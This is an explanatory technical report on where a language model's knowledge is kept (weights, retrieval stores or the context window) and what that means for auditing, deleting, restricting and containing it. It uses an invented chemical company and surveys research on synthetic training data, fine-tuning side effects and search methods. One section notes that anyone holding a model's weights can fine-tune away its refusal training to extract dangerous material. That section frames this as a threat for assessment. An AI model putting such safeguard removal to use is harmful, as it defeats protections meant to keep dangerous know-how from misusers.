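# Weights, retrieval or context window: where a language model's knowledge is kept, and what follows for audit, deletion, access and containment

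## Three places where a model's knowledge can sit

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. It can get facts from its training, which happens before anyone asks a question, or from the text it is given when someone asks one. Organisations that want a model to answer from their own documents therefore have three methods. They can train the model on the documents, have software search the documents for each question and give the model the passages it finds, or give the model all the documents at once. When everything works, the three methods give the same answer to the same question, but they differ when a customer wants a record erased or an auditor wants to know where a number came from.

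### The parts

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, software runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the predicted next piece with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual one more likely. The first and largest round, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI capabilities and risks. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round on chosen material, such as a collection of radiological images. After training, the weights stay fixed, even when the model answers questions.

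Models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters in Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. The context window is the text a model can read at once, measured in tokens. It has to hold the instructions, the question, any documents, the conversation so far and the answer. Text in the window does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to working memory and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's newest models, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI's specification for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

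For each token it reads, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with all the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values according to how well each key matches. The result at position t is the sum of α_tj · v_j over the tokens j up to t, where v_j is the value of token j and α_tj is its share of the mix. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software can store and reuse them in what is called the KV cache, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The cache is in effect a second, machine-readable copy of whatever is in the context window. This copy is large, at 0.33 megabytes per token for the open model Llama-3-70B, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

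An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it represents a whole passage and is used for search. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Software can then convert a question in the same way and look for the passages nearest to it.

The last part is the LoRA adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model produces a second model just as large, which becomes expensive for anyone who needs a dozen versions. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021)anointed no new full-size model but froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. The adapted model multiplies its input by W₀ + BA, where W₀ is an original weight matrix and B and A are two thin matrices. A square matrix 12,288 numbers wide holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 if the short side of each is four numbers long. For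 GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file for one adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Engineers can swap adapters while the model is running, or add an adapter to the base weights and later subtract it. But subtraction removes the whole adapter, so if it was trained on 5,000 documents, engineers can't use subtraction to remove just one.

### One fact, stored three ways

The rest of this report uses the example of an invented chemical company with 5,000 internal documents. They average 6,000 tokens (about ten pages) each, or about 30 million tokens in total. Most are data sheets, maintenance logs and minutes that are not worth stealing. Three need special care. The first is a client's personal record, which the company must erase if the client asks. The second is a memo to the board that only six people may read. The third is a process report that the plant's engineers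 need for their work, but that somebody else could use to make something dangerous.

Take first a harmless fact from one of the data sheets: an adhesive called K-20 cures at 62 °C.

Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on its archive. When the training text reaches "K-20 cures at", the model gives "62" a small probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each token given everything before it. With enough repetition, "62" becomes the likely continuation and, if the training has gone well, the likely answer when an engineer asks the question in different words. The data sheet itself is not stored in the model. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*,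 describe facts and linguistic patterns as distributed together over billions of opaque parameters, which makes it hard to inspect a single fact or to change it without disturbing other things.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the company leaves the model unchanged and builds a searchable store. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the method, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. The company would do the same with its archive. When an engineer asks about K-20, the software finds the passage from the data sheet and gives it to the model with the question as one input. Lewis and colleagues joined the two texts end to end. If someone corrects the data sheet to 65 °C and updates the store, the next search returns the new figure.

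Long-context prompting replaces the search by pasting the whole collection into the window, where the model finds the K-20 line as it reads. This cannot work for the whole archive, because its 30 million tokens are thirty times what a million-token window holds, and Anthropic's service returns an error when a prompt is too long. About 150 of the documents would fit, which is enough for the folder on one product line.

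Retrieved documents also end up in the context window. Anthropic defines RAG as a technique in which documents are "passed into the context window", and the computation is the same whether a search program or an employee put them there. The two methods therefore differ in where the lasting copy is kept and who or what selects the text the model reads, not really in the kind of memory they use.

| Method | Where the lasting copy sits | Who selects what the model reads |
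|---|---|---|
| Training | In the weights or an adapter | Whoever assembled the training data, long before the question |
| Retrieval | In the document store, with its embeddings | Search software, afresh for each question |
| Long-context prompting | In the original files | The person or program that writes the prompt |

The right-hand column matters because whatever selects text when a question is asked can also check who is asking. Knowledge in the weights has no such selection step, since the model uses the same weights in every answer, for every user.

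Researchers have several names for this divide. Lewis and colleagues called their model's weights its parametric memory and the index of passages its non-parametric memory. In *Rethinking Memory in AI*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish parametric memory from "contextual" memory, their term for explicit information outside the weights. They describe parametric memory as fast and persistent but opaque and hard to update selectively. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. A test is called closed-book if the model gets no documents and open-book if the relevant document is in its context window.

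In an early experiment, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date. They then asked the same model who held each post. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The weights were identical in all four runs, so the difference came from the index.

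### The same fact in several places

Even so, a company that keeps its facts in a document store has not necessarily kept them out of the weights. In another test, Lewis and colleagues had the model write quiz questions about Hemingway, with passages naming the novels in the window. After the first words of a title, the model no longer depended on any particular passage. They then gave the words "The Sun" to a version without retrieval, and it completed "The Sun Also Rises", so the title was in the weights as well as the index. This overlap is normal, because most retrieval methods add outside text and leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact, as *Co-LMLM* (2026) observes. The exceptions are models designed from the start to look facts up. Zhao and colleagues excluded the factual values in their training text from the training objective, so that the model learned to query a database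 instead of memorising them. Later work calls these limited memory language models.

Commercial products add more copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which surrounds its models with web access, filters and other software. Developers keep such systems current with further fine-tuning and connections to databases. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, lists training, the conversation and the model's own lookups as sources of Claude's answers. It also describes notes that Claude writes in one conversation and the software inserts at the start of the next, and summaries that replace a conversation when the context window is nearly full.

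These copies have different lifespans. A KV cache usually lasts for one session, while edited weights and trained add-on modules persist across sessions, as the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out. Knowledge can also move from a short-lived or external form into a lasting one. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a method that writes external knowledge into a trained memory module while the language model itself stays frozen.

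The invented company keeps the client's original record on a server. The retrieval store holds the record's text in passages, with an embedding for each. Last spring's adapter, trained on the full archive, may have absorbed some of it. This morning a sales assistant pasted the record into a chat, which put it in a context window and a KV cache, and the software saved a note about the client for future chats. Deleting the file from the server would remove only the original copy.

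### Four demands

Where a company should keep a piece of knowledge depends on what it must be able to do with that knowledge. Four questions cover most of what auditors, clients and regulators are likely to want, and each answer can be tested.

*Which source produced this answer?* This question applies to all 5,000 documents. If the assistant answers 62 °C, an auditor should be able to find the document responsible. A data sheet that agrees with the answer is not enough, because the number may have come from the weights while the software displayed a matching sheet beside it. A tester can change the figure in the sheet to 71, update the store and ask again. If the answer changes to 71, the assistant used the sheet. If it stays at 62, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps a duplicate of the sheet or the weights.

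If the client's record is gone after deletion, the system should behave like one that never held it. The tester has to ask for the record in many ways, including by requesting fragments of it and by asking about other people's files that mention the client. A refusal doesn't count as a pass, since a system can withhold information it still has.

The board memo must remain available to six people and no one else. To test whether an unauthorised user can obtain it, the tester logs in as a seventh employee and asks for the memo, then for a summary of it, then for a single figure from its second page. The tester must also log in as one of the six and check that the memo is still available, because an assistant that refused everyone would otherwise pass.

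*Can a determined misuser obtain it?* The process report calls for a harsher test than the memo. Unlike the seventh employee, who is typing questions into a chat box, a determined misuser has time, skill and money, and may have the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, including to undo the training that taught the model to refuse. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a departing employee could copy the company's base model and 35-megabyte adapter onto a memory stick. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm possible after malicious fine-tuning, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate it. In practice, the answer tends to be an estimate of how many hours, training examples or dollars it takes to get the report's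 contents out of the model, and whether the misuser could have got them more easily from a library.

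## Writing knowledge into the weights by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on documents, like pretraining, raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. Engineers usually write this as a loss to be made smaller. For a document made up of the tokens t₁ to t_m and a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log P(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}; θ),

and for a whole archive the training software adds up the losses of all the documents. A token that the model already expects adds almost nothing. If the model gives "62" a probability of 0.1% after "K-20 cures at", that token adds 6.9 to the loss, and at 50% it adds only 0.7. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model could not have guessed, and in a data sheet many of those are the facts.

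But the loss only measures how well the model continues this text in this order. The plant's engineer will ask which adhesive she can use on a part that must stay below 65 °C. A model can bring the loss on the data sheet close to zero by memorising its sentences and still get her question wrong.

### Why a fact needs many phrasings

The best-known case of this is the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A". Minimising the loss on "K-20 cures at 62 °C" raises the probability of "62" after "K-20 cures at". It does not directly raise the probability of "K-20" after "The adhesive that cures at 62 °C is", because that sequence never occurred in the training text.

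Allen-Zhu and Li then studied the problem in controlled experiments on small language models, separating how a model learns to store a fact from how it learns to recall it when asked. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) cites their results as evidence that a model may need thousands of examples of a fact to acquire it. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a few question-and-answer pairs in the training data improve recall, even of facts that none of the pairs mention.

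Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, checked that last finding on a technical handbook. They trained one model on the handbook alone and another on the handbook plus questions from its first three chapters. Adding the questions raised closed-book accuracy by 26.4 percentage points on those chapters, but the benefit spread only slightly to the other two, where accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

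Public facts such as the capital of France already appear on thousands of web pages, phrased in thousands of ways. But the chemical company's archive may give K-20's curing temperature once in a data sheet and perhaps again in a maintenance log.

### The early verdict for retrieval

For a while, the evidence heavily favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to help write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They tested three models, each with 7 billion weights, that had finished training before these events. They either fine-tuned the models on the relevant Wikipedia text or left the weights unchanged and supplied passages by search.

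One of the models, Mistral 7B, answered 48.1% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning raised that to 50.4%, fine-tuning on ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%, and retrieval without fine-tuning raised it to 87.5%. Fine-tuning without paraphrases lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Retrieval gave lower scores with a fine-tuned model than with the original model.

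The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the store. But retrieval also beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on older exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, where it had no such advantage. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the more reliable choice. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for every model, and they suggested that a new fact has to appear in many forms before a model learns it; ten paraphrases were far too few.

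### Rewriting a small archive into a large one

Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. After training on the original text, the model answered closed-book questions less accurately than it had before.

GPT-4 then expanded the collection to 455 million tokens with a method called EntiGraph. It first lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document, then uses the document to write new texts about how pairs and triplets of them relate. Training on these texts raised the model's closed-book accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. The model without this training reached 60.35% with retrieval, so training produced just over 80% of the gain from retrieval. As the amount of text grew, plain paraphrasing helped much less than EntiGraph.

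It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which knowledge is a table with a row and a column for every entity. Training on the original documents fills in only the pairs that occur together. One document may mention that K-20 seals a certain pump, and another sentence may place the pump in hall 3, but no sentence connects K-20 with hall 3. In each round of rewriting, the generator picks two entities at random, looks for a chain of known relations between them, and writes out the direct connection if it finds a chain. After t rounds, the share of the table that the model has learned is roughly

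Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ_k μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share of relations that the documents state outright, and C is the share that chains can eventually reach. Some pairs are easier to fill in than others, so a_k is the chance of filling a pair of type k in one round, and μ(k) is the proportion of pairs of that type. The curve rises quickly, then more slowly, and then flattens. It fits the measured accuracies well up to 455 million tokens. In this model, rewriting cannot teach a fact that does not follow from the documents.

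EntiGraph connects entities only within one document, and it is less clear how much this matters. In *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025), EntiGraph's benefit on questions spanning several documents levelled off once the synthetic text exceeded 1.5 times the original. But in *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EntiGraph on 609 articles, and closed-book accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 60.9% to 85.4%. Their own method reached a slightly higher 86.6% with seven fixed prompts that ask for things like a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation.

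### How training overtook retrieval

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) first scaled up four existing methods of producing synthetic text, including EntiGraph, using a 70-billion-weight model to generate up to 700 million tokens. With all four, performance levelled off below that of retrieval, but training on a mixture of two kinds of synthetic text surpassed retrieval.

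1. A small model reads each document and writes questions about it.
2. A larger model answers each question with a short explanation. The explanation matters: training on bare answers gave poor accuracy.
3. The larger model suggests strategies for learning this particular document, and then rewrites the document following one of them. This step comes from an earlier method called Active Reading.
4. The instruction for each rewrite also names one of the questions from step 1 and asks the model to focus on it. Han and colleagues call this focal rewriting. Without it, the rewrites differ in style but keep returning to the same few topics.
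5. The software labels the texts with their source, such as the story's title or the company's name, so that the trained model can connect a fact with the right document.
6. Training uses equal amounts of questions and rewritten documents, plus 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting, and goes through everything twice.

Questions and rewritten documents seem to have different effects. Training on questions about medical records helped a model learn the QuALITY stories, although the questions contained nothing about the stories. Han and colleagues infer that questions mainly teach a model how to recall what it has stored, a skill that carries over between subjects, while rewritten documents mainly supply the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier made much the same distinction between storing knowledge and extracting it.

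The full recipe produced these accuracies, in per cent, with two 8-billion-weight models on three sets of documents:

| Documents | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
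| FinanceBench (company reports) | Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench (company reports) | Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six settings, by a relative 2.6% on average, which is one or two percentage points at these accuracies. Some of the differences come down to a few questions. Llama's 1.2-point lead on LongHealth, which has 400 questions, is about five questions. On FinanceBench, which has only 150, Llama's win and Qwen's loss are each between five and seven questions. The QuALITY result is the most reliable because it is based on 4,609 questions.

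Combining fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in every setting, by 9.1% on average, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had found that fine-tuning made results with retrieval worse. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned model can use what it learned when the search returns the wrong passage. Bhushan and colleagues found that training raised accuracy from 54.2% to 79.3% on questions about their technical handbook where the search had failed. The same method helped less on a sample of QuALITY articles, raising accuracy from 14.7% to 21.8%.

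The retrieval system that training beat had a sound search step. An 8-billion-weight embedding model fetched the 128 passages nearest to each question, and a second model of the same size reread them and kept the best eight. Search also isn't the main difficulty on QuALITY. With a similar set-up, Yang and colleagues found that the right article was among the top eight results for 99.6% of questions but accuracy was only 60%, so most of the mistakes happened after the model had been given the right article.

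The weaker part of the baseline was the model that read the retrieved passages, because Han and colleagues used the same small model that they later trained. The trained version had also learned from hundreds of millions of tokens of explanation written by a model nearly nine times its size, while the untrained one had only the passages. The comparison is fair for a company that has to run a small model on its own machines, but a company that can rent a large model has another option. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, scored 86% on QuALITY with the whole article in its context window. No 8-billion-weight model in the table comes near that score, with training, retrieval or both.

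On easier questions, a small fine-tuned model can answer almost as well without the document as the original model can with it. Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Wikipedia passages, using questions whose answers are phrases from the text. The trained model scored 91.27% closed-book, and the original model scored 91.38% with the correct passage supplied. To reach that score, they expanded the passages about 4,000-fold.

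A small model fine-tuned on enough synthetic text can match or slightly beat the same model using retrieval, and combining the two works better still. The rule that retrieval beats fine-tuning therefore no longer holds in general. It came from experiments that used far too little training text.

### What it would cost the company

Larger models need less synthetic text. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen models on QuALITY and estimated how much synthetic text each would need to match retrieval. The estimates were 102 times the original number of tokens for the 14-billion-weight model, 142 times for the 8-billion model, 177 times for the 4-billion model and 813 times for the 1.7-billion model.

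These ratios are extrapolated from runs that stopped at 88 million tokens, by extending the fitted lines until they meet the retrieval score. QuALITY has about 1.6 million tokens by the paper's count, so 102 times the original is about 163 million, nearly double the largest run. For the smallest model, the line meets the retrieval score at about 1.3 billion tokens.

The ratio of 102 gives about 3.1 billion tokens of synthetic text for the chemical company's 30 million tokens. The ratio is itself an extrapolation, and here it is extended to an archive nearly twenty times the size and full of data sheets instead of stories. The closest thing to a check is FinanceBench, whose 1,367 documents hold about 22 million tokens, and one of the two models tested on it failed to match retrieval.

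For the computing, Han and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND,

where M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N the number in the model being trained, D the number of synthetic tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations. Their largest run, with M at 70 billion, N at 8 billion and D at 700 million, comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its full rated speed. With a 14-billion-weight model and 3.1 billion tokens, the company would need about 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 96 hours. The second pass over the text adds another 36 hours or so. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it is still within reach of a medium-sized firm.

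Checking the text would be harder than paying for it. Nobody at the company will read three billion tokens of machine-written rewrites, and any mistakes in them will be trained into the weights. Yang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both reduce this risk, but don't remove it, by giving the generator the source document as it writes. Tang and colleagues also instruct it to stick to the text.

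The company probably could not keep all this in a 35-megabyte adapter like the one Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3. Han and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to teach QuALITY to a Llama 8B model through LoRA, which reached 59.3%, compared with 68.2% for their own model. Bhushan and colleagues did use LoRA successfully, but only on one handbook at a time or on ten articles.

### Errors about things the model used to get right

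Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on facts it didn't already know gives more wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their results as showing that the effect grows with the share of new facts in the training data. Researchers in this area call these wrong answers hallucinations, a word that elsewhere covers any confident falsehood.

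Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment to find the cause. They asked a small Qwen model thousands of simple questions in several ways, and sorted the facts into those it always got right and those it never did. They then trained it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had always got right, which they had kept out of the training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. It did not fall this way when they trained the model on the known facts alone. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the effect.

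There were three plausible explanations. The model might be running out of capacity, it might be learning to answer even when it has no basis to, or the new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To test these, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented facts about invented places. When the places had names that sounded like cities, such as "Bergadena", the model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of facts. When the places had random codes for names, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Interference between similar names can explain this difference, but a lack of capacity or a general habit of answering can't.

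This may help the chemical company a little, because product codes such as K-20 look more like random codes than like names. Its client records, however, are full of surnames that also belong to other people. Nobody has tested an archive like this one, and 5,000 documents about similar adhesives could interfere with one another. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more likely in unrelated contexts too, so the model might start giving "62" as the curing temperature of other products.

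The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues recommend is self-distillation. They freeze a copy of the model early in training and add a second term to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ; θ_i).

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy θ_i, and λ sets how much this second term counts. The model can still learn the new facts, but changes to its other predictions increase the loss. With the second term, forgetting of old facts fell from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Simpler ways of limiting changes to the weights, including LoRA, were much less effective.

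Another option is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This protected the old facts well, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. A company could use this method to change a model's tone, but not to teach it the contents of an archive. The same is true of filtering unfamiliar facts out of the training data, because those are the facts the company would want the model to learn from the archive.

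These experiments used short, isolated facts, and it is unclear how far the numbers apply to training on hundreds of millions of tokens of varied text. Han and colleagues mixed in web text as a precaution against forgetting but left a closer study of it to later work.

### Losing skills and picking up a slant

Facts are not all that a model can lose. Developers usually train a model in two stages, first on general text to make a base model and then on instructions and answers to make an assistant. More training on plain documents tends to wear away the second stage, so the model becomes worse at doing what users ask. Bhushan and colleagues get round this by training an adapter on the base model and then adding it to the assistant version:

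θ* = θ_I + α · Δθ.

Here θ_I is the assistant's weights, Δθ is the change that the documents produced in the base model, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that change to apply. This method gave better closed-book answers than training the assistant directly on synthetic questions. It works only if the developer publishes the base model as well as the assistant, and many don't.

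Synthetic questions can also bias a model if they cover a topic unevenly. One article in the tests discussed both short-term and long-term risks of AI, but the question generator produced several questions about the short-term risks and only one about the long-term ones. Models trained mainly on such questions often answered with the short-term risks when asked about the long-term ones, even when the retrieved passage in the context window contained the right answer.

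### Correcting a single fact

Changing K-20's curing temperature to 65 °C takes one edit in the document store, but there is no single place to correct it in the weights. If the company expanded its archive 102-fold for fine-tuning, the 6,000-token data sheet became about 612,000 tokens of questions and rewrites, many of which state or rely on the old temperature.

Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, measured how well current methods handle such corrections. They collected results from cancer trials, each stating that one treatment is better than, worse than or no different from another. They used twelve methods to add 283 results from 2025 onwards to five models of 4 to 8 billion weights, in 48 weekly batches. After each update they asked for the fact in the original wording, in different words and with the two treatments swapped. They also asked open questions that require the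 fact as a step in the reasoning, and requested treatment recommendations that should reflect it.

Continued fine-tuning did best overall. It raised accuracy by 49 points on the original wording, 36 on the paraphrase and 19 on the swapped version, but barely changed it on reasoning and recommendations. The reversal curse has therefore weakened since 2023 but still exists, and a model that can reproduce an update may still give advice that doesn't reflect it.

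The models could do the harder tasks when Thede and colleagues put the right evidence in the context window, which raised accuracy by 20 to 50 points on every type of question. Retrieval raised accuracy by at most 11 points, on the original wording, because the keyword search had the right document among its top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models sometimes failed to use the evidence when they had it. For small models and closely similar documents, both methods can therefore fail, mostly because the search misses the fact or the fine-tuned model can't use it.

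The fine-tuning methods also lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates as later ones arrived. The method that retained the most did so by repeating old examples alongside new ones, which is of limited help when the facts are largely unrelated.

Another family of methods tries to find the weights responsible for one fact and change only those. These methods were the least safe in these tests. On the original wording of the question, MEMIT gained 21 points and AlphaEdit lost 9. Both damaged the models' general abilities and their answers about neighbouring facts, and the damage grew with each edit. Methods that attach a lookup table to the model avoided most of this damage but often failed when the question was reworded. GRACE, for example, gained 46 points on the original wording and half a point on the paraphrase.

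None of the twelve methods rewrote each update a hundred times, as Han and colleagues did. Doing so might well improve the results on reasoning, but every corrected data sheet would then require a small training project. The company would have to generate new text about K-20 at 65 °C, mix in enough old material to protect the model's other knowledge, train the model, and then check that its curing temperatures for the other adhesives hadn't changed.

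## Fetching documents at the moment of the question

If the company keeps its archive in a document store, an employee can correct K-20's curing temperature by editing one data sheet. But an engineer who asks for the temperature may not get the new figure if the search misses the edited sheet or the model answers from its weights instead.

### From document to prompt

The software first splits every document into passages called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's search service, gives a default length of 800 tokens, with a new chunk starting every 400. Because neighbouring chunks overlap by half, a sentence cut off at the end of one usually appears whole in the next. A 6,000-token document makes 14 chunks, so the chemical company's archive makes about 70,000.

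Where a document is split into chunks affects what the search finds. Sayyad (2026), in *Companies can build RAG in days*, gives the example of a technical document with a table of settings and a paragraph of exceptions to it. If the two end up in different chunks, the search may find the table and miss the exceptions. Larger chunks reduce this risk but bring in more irrelevant text.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (256 by default in OpenAI's file-search tool). The software stores the embeddings in an index, which lets it find the nearest ones quickly without checking all 70,000. Most indexes are approximate and occasionally miss a close match.

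All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the software scores passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖).

The top line multiplies the question's list q and the passage's list p number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of q and p as vectors makes the score depend only on how closely their directions agree, and a score of 1 means they point the same way. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

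OpenAI's guide scores three passages against the question "When did we go to the moon?":

| Cosine similarity | Passage | Overlap in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969. | 0% |
| 0.43 | The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong. | 27% |
| 0.28 | When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious. | 40% |

Cosine similarity ranks the right passage first even though that passage shares no words with the question. Counting shared words would have ranked the moon cake passage first.

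The embedding model processed each passage before anyone knew the question, so the list of numbers it produced is only a general summary of the passage. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a passage together. It is more accurate but much slower, so the software uses it only on a shortlist, such as the 128 passages that Han and colleagues cut down to eight. The software then puts the best passages into the prompt with the question. OpenAI's tool adds at most 20 chunks by default, or 16,000 tokens, which is less than 2% of a million-token window.

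### Searching by words

Keyword search is older and needs no embeddings. The standard method, BM25, ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the question's words, and gives rare words more weight. A simpler tool, grep, returns every line that contains an exact string or pattern.

Keyword search works well for identifiers. An engineer who types "K-20" wants passages about that adhesive, but an embedding search may return passages about similar ones. Sayyad warns of the same problem with contract numbers and error codes. Many systems therefore run both kinds of search and merge the results by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses each passage's position in the two lists, so their scores don't have to be comparable. OpenAI's tool does this, and also rewrites the user's question and splits complicated questions into several searches.

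### Letting the model search

In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if they are not enough. Mistral's product announcement *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a question about total US defence spending in calendar year 1953, with the figures in scanned Treasury bulletins. One search found the figures for January to June. A second, reworded search found the bulletin for February 1954, where the model opened page 15 and found a table with all twelve months.

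Mistral also tested the method on FinanceBench, the set of questions about company reports that Han and colleagues used. The model GLM-5.2 answered 26.7% correctly after a single search, 79.3% when it could search repeatedly, and 86% when it could also open and navigate documents. Part of this gain comes from a weak starting point, since Mistral used default settings throughout, and Han and colleagues got roughly twice as many right from a single round of retrieval with much smaller models.

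Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA measured the search step alone in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. When they let a language model call the same embedding model repeatedly, the average score rose by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale for the choice and order of the top ten results. But a query took 107 seconds instead of 0.67, and the language model read about 764,000 tokens, nearly fifty times as many as OpenAI's 20 chunks contain. That may be acceptable for a safety review, but probably not for an engineer looking up a curing temperature.

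Repeated searching also makes the quality of the search tool less important. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that searching repeatedly closed more than half of the gap between strong and weak embedding models. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a test on computer code, the same language model did about equally well with keyword search, embedding search, a mixture of the two, or an ordinary command line. Choosing the wrong file from the candidates held it back.

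*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the context window, grep beat embedding search with every combination of model and agent software. The margin ranged from 23 points for a small Gemini model to less than two for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. When the software saved the results to a file for the model to open, embedding search won in five of ten combinations. The software mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, the same Claude model scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another. The program with the higher score supplied 15 embedding-search results at the start of every question, including in its grep runs.

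Current coding products differ on this point. Claude Code reads files and searches them with grep, without an index, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, indexes the code as embeddings and reports 12.5% higher accuracy with embedding search and grep together than with grep alone. When GitHub added embedding search to its coding agent, tasks took 2% less time and quality stayed the same, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026). Code is full of exact names, which makes it easier to search with grep. The company's minutes and client letters are less regular, so the company has more reason to use both methods.

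### When the search misses something

A wrong answer can mean that the search missed the evidence or the model misread it. To separate the two, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used 2,255 questions in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, each needing two to four facts from different articles in a collection of 609 news articles. The top ten passages from an embedding search contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

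They then gave 50 of the questions to three models. In one condition, the models read passages that the search had found in the whole collection. In the other, they read all the articles with the needed facts, mixed with 20 irrelevant articles. These are the results in per cent:

| | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages | Needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every fact present | 28 | 90 | 100 |
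| GPT-5 correct | 60 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct | 48 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash correct | 44 | 66 | 78 |

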